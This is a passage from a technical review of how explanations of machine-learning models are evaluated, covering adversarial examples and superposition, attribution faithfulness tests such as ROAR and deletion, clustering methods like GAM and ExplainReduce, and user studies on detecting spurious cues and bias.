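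The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues say they meant only that many attacks exploit real features, not that all do, so removing a model's bugs would not be enough to make it robust. Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks find features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between features and bugs, and uses "adversarial bugs" only for attacks that rely on blind spots in one particular set of weights.

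Both kinds of attack explain the model faithfully, but they support different conclusions about the data. If an attack on a bank's model also works on new models trained on similar applications, it probably exploits a pattern in those applications, and retraining won't remove it. If it works only on the bank's model, the cause is more likely an accident of training, which a retrained model may not share.

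The features view also creates a problem for readable explanations. Ilyas and colleagues argue that techniques that force explanations to look natural hide features the model uses. As long as a model relies on patterns that people can't see, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the model and meaningful to a person. This counts against attack methods that delete noise from the finished picture. Feature-level attacks don't need to delete anything because they search only among recognisable patterns, but they will miss anything else the model depends on.

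It is less certain how general these invisible regularities are. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cites evidence that non-robust features are less effective for networks trained without labels, such as those trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The patterns may be real properties of the photographs but help mainly with assigning labels.

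### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store information. A layer with 20 units has 20 perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than 20 concepts by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If concept $j$ has the direction $v_j$ and is present to degree $a_j$, then reading it from the layer gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i) .$$

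The sum is interference from the other concepts. In ordinary data few concepts are present at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can make it large by weakly activating many concepts together. If 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with the target by 0.05, activating each to 0.2 adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the reading, as if the target concept were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each input was active less often, the networks packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced this packing, which is called superposition. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly, so they tested only whether greater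 robustness reduces it. They compared ResNet-18 networks with different degrees of robustness, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate concepts. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if these networks contained less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because anything else that made the activity easier to reconstruct would have the same effect. Gorton and Lewis claim only that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, though they think it may be the main one.

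Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated in advance what the best attack should look like. Their artificial task gives each class its own inputs, and the class with the largest total is the right answer. A linear network must pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. If $W_e$ maps the inputs to the narrow layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, the most efficient change from $j$ to $k$ is proportional to

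$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j) .$$

The attacks that Stevinson and colleagues found by projected gradient steps had an average cosine similarity to this prediction of between 0.92 and 0.97. This match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. Their result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of directions in the networks became more alike. They also found the predicted structure in image classifiers to which they had added a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

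On this account, an attack can change inputs that are unrelated to the target class in the data. Suppose a bank's network stores "owns a boat" and "has a steady job" in overlapping directions because few applicants mention boats. Adding a boat to an application would then raise its score. An auditor could correctly report that boat ownership affects the score, but could not conclude from this that boat owners in the training data had repaid their loans more often.

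Superposition also makes transfer a weaker test of whether an attack exploits a real regularity. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their concepts in similar ways, so the boat might raise the score in a retrained model too. The experiment with relabelled images doesn't settle the question either, because Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks activate combinations of useful concepts from which a new network can learn. A researcher has to look at the directions inside the network to separate interference from evidence. Stevinson and colleagues could do this because the last layer of a classifier has one labelled direction for each class, but the concepts in earlier layers have no labels.

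## Tests on ordinary trained models

A bank that wants to explain a model it already uses has no planted cause to check the explanation against. It can instead check whether the explanation identifies the same features as another model trained on the same data or other explanation methods. It can also change the identified features and see how the model responds. Only this last test measures how the bank's own model behaves, and it also has problems.

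### Agreement with another model

Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones using 23 features, such as odour, habitat and spore-print colour. It classified about 99% of unseen mushrooms correctly. They computed attributions for 1,000 mushrooms with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LIME, then used GAM with the Spearman distance to group each method's attributions into three clusters. With DeepLIFT, spore-print colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest.

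As an outside check, they trained XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees, on the same task and ranked the features by their importance to the trees. On average, 7 of GAM's top 10 features were also in XGBoost's top 10. Two random lists of 10 from 23 features would share 4.3 on average, and 7 or more only about 3% of the time, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

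But a method that doesn't use the network could do just as well. If it ranked features by how strongly each one correlates with the label "poisonous" in the data, its list would overlap heavily with XGBoost's, because XGBoost learned from the same labels. The overlap therefore shows that GAM's list contains features useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the network uses them.

A mismatch would be just as hard to interpret. If a loan dataset records both income and tax paid, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on tax. A correct explanation of the first model would not match the second. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that two models can perform equally well but learn different interactions between features.

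XGBoost's ranking is also a doubtful guide to which features XGBoost itself relies on most. Ibrahim and colleagues call its importance measure an "F1 score", which normally measures a classifier's accuracy. They probably mean the "F score" on XGBoost's own charts, which by default counts how often the trees split on a feature. A feature that settles most cases with a single split can therefore score lower than one the trees use many times for small corrections.

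The comparison also doesn't test GAM's division into subpopulations, which is what it adds to a plain average of the attributions, because XGBoost supplies only one list of features for all mushrooms. With DeepLIFT, GAM's three clusters shared 8 of their top 10 features on average, so a plain average would probably have matched XGBoost's list about as well.

The test on iris flowers does compare subpopulations. The network used four measurements to classify flowers into three species, and was right for 90% of held-out flowers. GAM's three clusters of LIME attributions matched the three species, except for one misplaced flower. Ibrahim and colleagues compared each cluster's medoid with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained to separate that species from the other two. The table shows both sets of weights, with the absolute coefficients rescaled to add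 up to 1, as GAM's weights do.

| Feature | Setosa, GAM | Setosa, logistic | Versicolor, GAM | Versicolor, logistic | Virginica, GAM | Virginica, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Sepal width | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Petal length | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Petal width | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

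For virginica the two models rank all four features in the same order. For setosa they disagree sharply: petal length has the largest weight in the logistic regression but only 3% in GAM. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this exception but still take the comparison as evidence that the feature weights are right. Petal length and petal width are closely correlated in these flowers, so one model can use petal length where another uses petal width. This can explain the mismatch for setosa, but it also makes the match for virginica weak evidence that the weights are right.

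The silhouette score of 0.95 for three clusters is not evidence that the attributions are correct either. If LIME explained the network's output for the predicted species, it was describing a different function for each of the three species, so three well-separated clusters would be expected. The silhouette score shows that attributions for the same species are similar, which would also be true if they were all wrong in the same way.

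### Agreement between explanation methods

All three local methods put odour and spore-print colour among the most important mushroom features. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods failed for unrelated reasons. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both measure from a baseline, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose one at which the network's output was nearly neutral. A poor choice of baseline could have distorted both methods' results in the same way.

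Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured how far agreement between methods can be trusted. They worked with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews. A sparse autoencoder split the activity of one of the model's layers into 32,768 features, which here are directions of internal activity and not input variables. The study then had three stages:

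1. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a review was positive.
2. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to score each feature's influence on the probe.
3. They increased the features one at a time inside the language model and recorded how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

For a probe with one hidden layer and the 116 features that passed a filter, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between their scores. The scores' correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they have found the features with a causal effect.

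That conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that SHAP was at fault. The scores explain the probe, while the effects were measured in the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed separated the two deliberately to test whether the features affect the language model itself. They also tested a linear probe, for which SHAP values are exact, and the correlation with effect size was still only 0.26, so the weak correlation must come largely from differences between the probe and the language model. A bank would face the same problem if it explained a simplified copy of its model, as FIMAP does with its surrogate.

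The evidence is also limited to one small model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, no single correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

### Attacking the same features again

AXAI builds its explanations from the pixels that an attack changes most, on the assumption that those pixels matter most to the network. Rahnama and Tseng tested this assumption by attacking images a second time and allowing only some of the features to change. They sorted the features by how the first attack had changed them, from the largest decrease to the largest increase. One set of attacks could change only the features at the two ends of this order, and another could change only those in the middle.

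The first two columns of numbers below give accuracy after each attack for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The last column is a calculation for comparison.

| Features open to attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Share of full effect in a random linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer 15% at each end | 0.16 | 0.07 | 89% |
| Outer 10% at each end | 0.26 | 0.13 | 81% |
| Outer 5% at each end | 0.45 | 0.25 | 66% |
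| Outer 1% at each end | 0.92 | 0.80 | 38% |
| Middle, 15% to 85% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 47% |
| Middle, 10% to 90% | 0.26 | 0.79 | 59% |
| Middle, 5% to 95% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 75% |
| Middle, 1% to 99% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 93% |

Attacking the outer 30% of features did far more damage than attacking the middle 70%. Rahnama and Tseng take this as confirmation that the strongly changed features affect predictions most.

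One figure in the table must be wrong. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 0.26 after an attack on the middle range from 10% to 90%, but 0.50 after an attack on the range from 5% to 95%. The wider range contains every feature in the narrower one, so attacking it should lower accuracy at least as much. The attack on the outer 10% also gives 0.26, which suggests a copying error. The correct accuracy for the 10% to 90% range probably lies between 0.50 and 0.78. The comparison at 15% doesn't depend on this figure.

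A more serious problem is that the test is circular. The first attack moves each feature roughly in proportion to its gradient, so the features at the two ends are those with the largest gradients. The second attack uses gradients too, and it naturally achieves more where they are large. A linear model makes the size of this effect clear. If the weights are $w$ and the attack has a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$, an attack confined to a set of features $S$ can lower the score by at most

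$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w_S \rVert_2 , \qquad \text{compared with } \varepsilon\,\lVert w \rVert_2 \text{ for an attack on all features.}$$

The last column of the table gives the share of the full effect that each attack achieves when the weights are random numbers from a normal distribution. Such a model has learned nothing, yet attacking its outer 30% of features achieves 89% of the full effect, and attacking the middle 70% achieves 47%. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the faulty entry, accuracy falls as this share rises, with one small exception. On ImageNet, attacking the outer features did more damage than would be expected from the random model. Rahnama and Tseng found that the changes have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would concentrate more of the effect in the outer features.

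The choice of 15% adds to the circularity because that was the average width at which a second attack changed the prediction. It is therefore unsurprising that attacks on the outer 15% usually succeed.

The test shows that the network depends on at least some of the outer features, because an attack confined to them can change the prediction. To show that these features matter more than others, the experimenters would have to change them by a method unrelated to the gradient, such as blurring, and compare the effect with that of the same change to an equal number of features chosen another way.

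### When "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

Rahnama and Tseng justify using one threshold for all inputs by noting that the mean changes did not differ significantly between images, with p-values of 0.55 to 0.70 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They conclude from this that the distributions are similar.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. A high value means the data are compatible with equal means, but they may be equally compatible with different means. To support a claim that the means are the same, the researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that any true difference is very likely smaller than that.

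The mean is also the wrong quantity to compare, because positive and negative changes cancel. Suppose an attack adds $0.01$ to half the pixels of one image and subtracts $0.01$ from the other half, then does the same with $0.05$ in a second image. The mean change is zero in both images, so a test of the means would show no difference, even though the changes are five times larger in the second image.

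The percentiles are more relevant because AXAI's threshold is a percentile. On CIFAR-10, Rahnama and Tseng report a 95% confidence interval of 0.01809 to 0.01812 for the average 85th percentile. This narrow interval describes the average over the test set, not the spread across individual images. Some of the consistency also comes from the attacker's settings. If every attack uses its full Euclidean budget on images of the same size, the root-mean-square change per pixel is the same in every image, whatever the network has learned.

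### Removing features, with and without retraining

The most common test of an attribution on an ordinary model is deletion, which removes features in order of importance and records how fast the model's score falls. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall faster than when features are removed in random order. Zhu and colleagues compared attack-based explanations using insertion scores, which come from running the same test in reverse.

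The score may also fall fast because the altered inputs are unlike the training data, and how unusual they are depends on the explanation method. Deleting the top pixels of a gradient map can leave speckles all over the image, while deleting LIME's top segments leaves a few blank patches in an otherwise normal photograph. The gradient map could rank higher in the comparison because its deletions produce more unusual images.

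Tabular data has the same problem. Replacing one field in a loan application can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, raise a similar objection to LIME and SHAP, which generate random inputs that may be physically impossible.

One remedy is to fill the gap with a plausible value instead of leaving it blank. But if the application still includes the tax the applicant paid, the most plausible income is close to the true one. The score will then hardly change, even if the model relies entirely on income.

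Another remedy is to retrain the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, under the name ROAR (remove and retrain). The test has four steps:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with a constant colour.
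3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so they are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have carried information that the rest of the image could not replace. Hooker and colleagues found that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. They also found that networks retrained on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed at random were still right more than 60% of the time, so much of the drop in accuracy without retraining must come from the unfamiliar inputs.

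Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Testing five methods at five levels of removal, with five networks each to average out chance, means training 125 networks. More importantly, the test is run on a different model from the one the explanation was about. Suppose the bank's model uses income and ignores tax paid, so a faithful explanation ranks income first. When the testers delete income and retrain, the new model learns to use tax paid and does just as well, so the faithful explanation fails the test.

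The shape of the blanked-out area can also reveal the correct label. If an attribution method marks the exact outline of a horse, deleting those pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. A method that finds the object precisely could then score worse than one that marks pixels at random.

Deletion can fail for another reason. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attributions on sentence edits with a known effect. In 100 pairs they deleted the only emotive word, and in another 100 they added a short clause containing one. They then checked whether attributions ranked the internal features that the edit had changed above randomly chosen features. SHAP did so 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions. Guessing would give 50%. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that a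 deleted word's features are no longer active, which leaves the attribution with little to score.

### One set of scores, several summaries

Even if every local attribution were correct, different ways of summarising them could give different global explanations. Okeson and colleagues ranked the same SHAP scores by four statistics, for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year:

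- The mean absolute score puts capital gains third and capital losses eighth.
- The range puts capital losses second, because a few people have extreme values.
- The typical range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of scores, so a few extreme cases no longer decide a feature's place.
- The frequency in the top three counts how often a feature is among the three most important for a person. For capital gains this is 20% of people, and for weekly working hours 34%, although the mean score for hours is much lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.73.

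These rankings are all correct. An auditor who wants to know what matters for most people should look at working hours, while one searching for data errors should start with capital losses. But a report that gives only the mean would make capital gains seem important for everyone, when they are among the main reasons for only one person in five.

All of the rankings leave out whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Keeping the signs when averaging doesn't solve this, as another part of Xie and Al-Moubayed's study shows. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average SHAP value is

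$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j\bigr) ,$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the sentences being explained and $\mu_j$ its average over the sentences that serve as the baseline. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance, and so is the sign of $\Phi_j$.

Suppose a feature has a weight of $+2$, so it only ever signals a positive review, and is active, with the value 1, in 5% of sentences. If 9 of the 100 baseline sentences happen to contain it, its average SHAP value is $2 \times (0.05 - 0.09) = -0.08$, even though its SHAP value in any sentence where it is active is $2 \times (1 - 0.09) = 1.82$.

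Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 sentences to test the effect of averaging. For each one, they removed features one at a time and compared the results with the SHAP values for that sentence and with the averages over 2,000 sentences. The table gives the mean rank correlations for features that were active in the sentence.

| Probe | What the scores should predict | SHAP for the sentence | Average SHAP |
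|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Size of the effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | Direction of the effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| One hidden layer | Size of the effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| One hidden layer | Direction of the effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The restriction to active features matters because removing an inactive feature changes nothing, and a sentence's own SHAP values largely reflect which features are active in it. When the comparison included inactive features, the sentence's own values seemed much better at predicting the size of the effect as well.

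After averaging, the scores predicted size no worse than before, but their correlation with direction became negative. The negative correlations may come from cases like the example, because an unusually high baseline average makes $\Phi_j$ large and gives it the opposite sign to the weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed say that averaging destroyed directional information, although the scores held little of it beforehand, with correlations of only 0.14 and 0.09.

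### Clustering heatmaps

GAM's inventors did not intend it for pixels, but Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to images in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap of pixel scores for every image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and clusters them. A person then looks for what the heatmaps in each cluster have in common.

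One test clustered heatmaps from an image classifier that predated deep networks and was good at recognising horses. In one cluster, the heatmaps highlighted a corner of the picture instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had a line of text in that corner naming the picture's source, and the classifier had learned to use it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this explanation on the classifier itself. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. This is much stronger evidence than agreement with another model, because the clusters suggested a specific dependence and a separate test, in which the input was changed, confirmed it. The photograph with the pasted tag is also less unusual than one with its pixels blanked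 out, because most of it is unchanged and the classifier had seen such tags in training.

The example suited the method because the tag was in the same place each time, so the heatmaps matched pixel by pixel, and because it appeared in a large group, a fifth of the images. Clustering heatmaps this way could easily miss a tag that appeared in a different place in each photograph, or in only 1% of them.

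### Keeping a few explanations that predict the model

ExplainReduce, the procedure that Seppäläinen and colleagues propose, judges explanations by how well they predict the model. It treats each local explanation as a small model in its own right, usually a linear one, that can be applied to any case. From several hundred of these it keeps a few, called proxies. If $f$ is the original model, $g_i$ a proxy and $\ell$ a measure of the error between their outputs, the coverage of a set $S$ of proxies is the share of the $n$ cases for which at least one proxy comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

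$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\, j : \min_{i \in S} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr) \le \varepsilon \,\bigr\}\Bigr| .$$

The program first picks the explanation that covers the most cases, then the one that adds the most new cases, and so on. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Other versions minimise the average error, or balance error against coverage.

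On twelve datasets, five proxies were often about as accurate as the full set of 500 explanations, and sometimes more accurate. In a smaller test with 100 LIME explanations, where the best answer could be computed exactly, five proxies covered 78% to 86% of cases on four datasets. The best possible coverage was 80% to 87%. Seppäläinen and colleagues call the average error "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better. The error-minimising version had up to about twice the lowest possible error on the cases used to choose the proxies, but on new cases the difference was at most about 20%.

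Coverage is a weaker measure than it looks, because a case counts as covered if any of the proxies fits, and finding out which one fits requires the original model's output. For example, if a model outputs the probability of approval, five proxies that always output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively would explain nothing, yet at least one of them would be within 0.1 of any applicant's score. The error on new cases is better evidence, because Seppäläinen and colleagues gave each new case the proxy of the most similar training case, without looking at the model's output.

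On the same census data that Okeson and colleagues used, a single linear model for everyone predicted the original model's output for new people more accurately than the full sets of local linear explanations did. It did so even though it covered only about 60% of people, which makes it look much worse than a set of local explanations. For these data, picking the wrong local explanation for a new person apparently added more error than the local detail removed.

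ExplainReduce and GAM can also group the same cases differently without either being wrong. For two applicants with income and savings of $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 1)$ in the earlier loan model, $f = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives contributions of $(3, 4)$ and $(9, 1)$. Savings contribute more to the first applicant's score, and income contributes more to the second's, so GAM can put them in different subpopulations. ExplainReduce needs only one proxy, because the same formula gives both scores.

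Anyone can test ExplainReduce's grouping on new applicants by comparing the proxies' predictions with the model's. GAM's medoids can't be tested this way, because a list of weights without signs or units doesn't predict a score. But accurate predictions don't make the proxies the only correct explanation. Seppäläinen and colleagues started from the observation that several local models often fit the same case almost equally well. Another set of five proxies might predict the bank model's scores just as accurately with different coefficients, for instance by using tax paid where the first set used income.

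## Studies with people and reports from use

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping the reader. To test whether it helps, researchers have to set a task that people would do better if they understood the model, such as predicting its next answer or finding a fault in it. Many studies instead ask people to read a chart or say which explanation they prefer.

### GAM's two user studies

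Ibrahim and colleagues ran two studies with home-equity credit applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. The data record which borrowers fell 90 days behind on their payments. For the first study, they chose seven features that help predict this, added three columns of random numbers and removed all the feature names. They trained a network on these ten features and showed 55 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a bar chart of GAM's explanation. The workers had to remove the three least important features, and they chose the random ones in 94% of cases, compared with the 30% expected from guessing. The 94% is probably a share of individual choices rather than of workers, since 155 out of 165 choices is 94%, while no number of workers out of 55 rounds to 94%.

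The workers only had to find the three shortest bars and had no feature names to guide them, so the study shows only that people can read a bar chart. A chart of average SHAP values might have worked just as well, but there was no comparison group. The more informative result is that GAM gave the random features the lowest weights, which can be checked without participants. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report retraining the network without the removed features. The task also didn't use GAM's subpopulations.

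In the second study, 55 credit-modelling practitioners saw explanations from GAM and from SP-LIME, which picks a small set of local explanations with broad coverage. When asked which one let them improve the model more intuitively, they split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. With 55 people, each share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small but conclude that GAM's results are intuitive to practitioners. But the practitioners only compared GAM with SP-LIME, and about two-thirds of them didn't choose it. A stronger test would have given each explanation to half of the practitioners, let them change the model, and compared the new models on applicants neither group had seen.

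Preference studies are still common. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated heatmaps from 1 to 5. They judged whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. A clear but wrong map could score well on both questions.

### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

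Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people notice that a model relies on a spurious cue. Such a cue goes along with a label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a spurious cue and others not to, then confirmed the difference by adding cues to new images. They classed a model as spurious if adding the cue switched its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

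The user study had 200 participants and a model that identified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, though only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field. A random half of the design warned people about possible spurious cues, and the other half did not. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation:

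- SmoothGrad is an attribution map that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures.
- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for the image in question.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
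|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower people's rating of the spurious model without changing their rating of the normal one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had been warned.

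The table gives at most weak evidence that SmoothGrad and TCAV helped people doubt the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw either method rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But the spurious model's rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and doubt is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to fix. People who received a warning and saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, so a one-point difference can appear even when no explanation was shown.

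TCAV can only test concepts that the user supplies. A user who suspects that the model relies on a hospital tag can collect pictures of tags and test for it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the problem did not show up in the scores for other concepts, which are the ones an unsuspecting user would test.

Attribution maps require no such guess, but they also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. For the dog classifiers, the plain gradient scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 and 0.73, respectively. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model used it. When the cue was a blurred background, no method scored above 0.35, even for models that relied on it.

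*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not whether people would notice it, which has to be tested with people.

### Predicting and correcting a model

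Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict the model's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants first saw images with the classifier's predictions and, in one condition, explanations. They then predicted its answers for new images without explanations, which might have given the answers away. One task used a husky-versus-wolf classifier with a planted bias. Another used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants had to learn from details such as the veins.

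The study also included a group who saw uninformative explanations, to test whether any explanation helps simply by making people look harder. This group predicted the classifier's output less well than people who saw no explanation. An unfaithful attribution can therefore make people's predictions worse. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer would not reveal this harm.

Explanations can also help people decide when to overrule a model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used a model to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heatmaps than when they saw only the model's output. This doesn't conflict with the results on spurious cues, because a radiologist can judge whether a highlighted spot is a lesion without knowing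 what the model relies on in general.

### Noticing that a model is unfair

With tabular data, an explanation can show which feature causes the problem. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 818 people who were not machine-learning experts. Participants saw decisions from loan models, some of which were biased, with charts from five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. They answered questions such as which feature mattered most for a decision, whether the model was fair, and whether they would trust it with their own loan.

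The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they were more likely to notice the bias. Charts that explicitly showed each feature's contribution improved both understanding and bias detection, although the effect on detection was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Changing the chart so that people noticed less bias raised their trust by a similar amount even though the model was just as biased, so a rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation works.

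These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, possibly because the tasks differ. A chart for a loan model has a bar labelled "race" or "sex", and most people already know that a lender shouldn't use it. A heatmap has no labels, so a person has to recognise the highlighted pixels as a tag and then realise that it is irrelevant. If a loan model used postcode as a stand-in for race, the chart would show only postcode, and the reader would again have to work out what was wrong.

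Accurate information can also distract people from a fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, it is right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would score by predicting that everyone passes. Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help, in one of three conditions:

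- The first group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and basic facts about where the model came from.
- The second group also saw statistics on its accuracy.
- The third group saw all of this, along with charts of how the candidate compared with others and the profiles of three similar candidates.

All of the information was correct, but none of it showed how the model produced its outputs, and no participant correctly described what the model was doing. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that saw more information.

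The study by Correll and colleagues shows a risk for any report that adds charts to an attribution that has missed the important feature. It is not evidence against attribution, because they deliberately left out feature importances, which would have exposed the model.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, studied the effect of telling people about a bias directly rather than helping them discover it. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions. When the display labelled a model's recommendations as having high or low ethnic bias, participants decided more fairly than they did without any AI advice. But the improvement over unlabelled, balanced recommendations was marginal, and the bias labels came from a random number generator, not an analysis of a model.

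### GAM in credit-risk assessment

Capital One's patent on GAM, *Techniques to perform global attribution mappings to provide insights in neural networks* (2023), covers a system that a lender might use. The system applies GAM to credit-risk cases and uses the medoids to determine "a bias in the neural network", which features the network should include, or both. According to the patent's description, a computer could use these findings to adjust the network.

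The claims don't explain how to identify a bias from the medoids. Suppose the medoid for a group of 2,000 applicants gives age 30% of the importance. This suggests that the model uses age when scoring them, but because the weight is unsigned, it doesn't show whether older applicants gain or lose. To establish a bias, the lender would have to compare decisions or errors for older and younger applicants with similar finances. GAM doesn't make this comparison, but it could help the lender choose which applicants to include.

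The patent shows what Capital One wanted to protect, but not whether the bank uses GAM to review real credit decisions or whether doing so has improved them. Its evidence comes from tests in the original paper, including those on the artificial groups, the mushrooms and the credit data with random features. Both documents come from GAM's developers, so the patent adds no independent support.

The home-equity data record who fell behind on payments, so Ibrahim and colleagues could have run a more useful test by comparing predicted and actual late payments in each subpopulation. They report no such comparison. If the model predicted that 10% of borrowers would fall behind in each of two subpopulations, and the true rates were 10% and 20%, the lender would know that the model was underestimating the risk in the second group, and that group's medoid would suggest which features to examine first.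 If the error rates were the same in every subpopulation, the clusters might still describe the model correctly but would be less useful for finding its mistakes.

### Changing the inputs of large models

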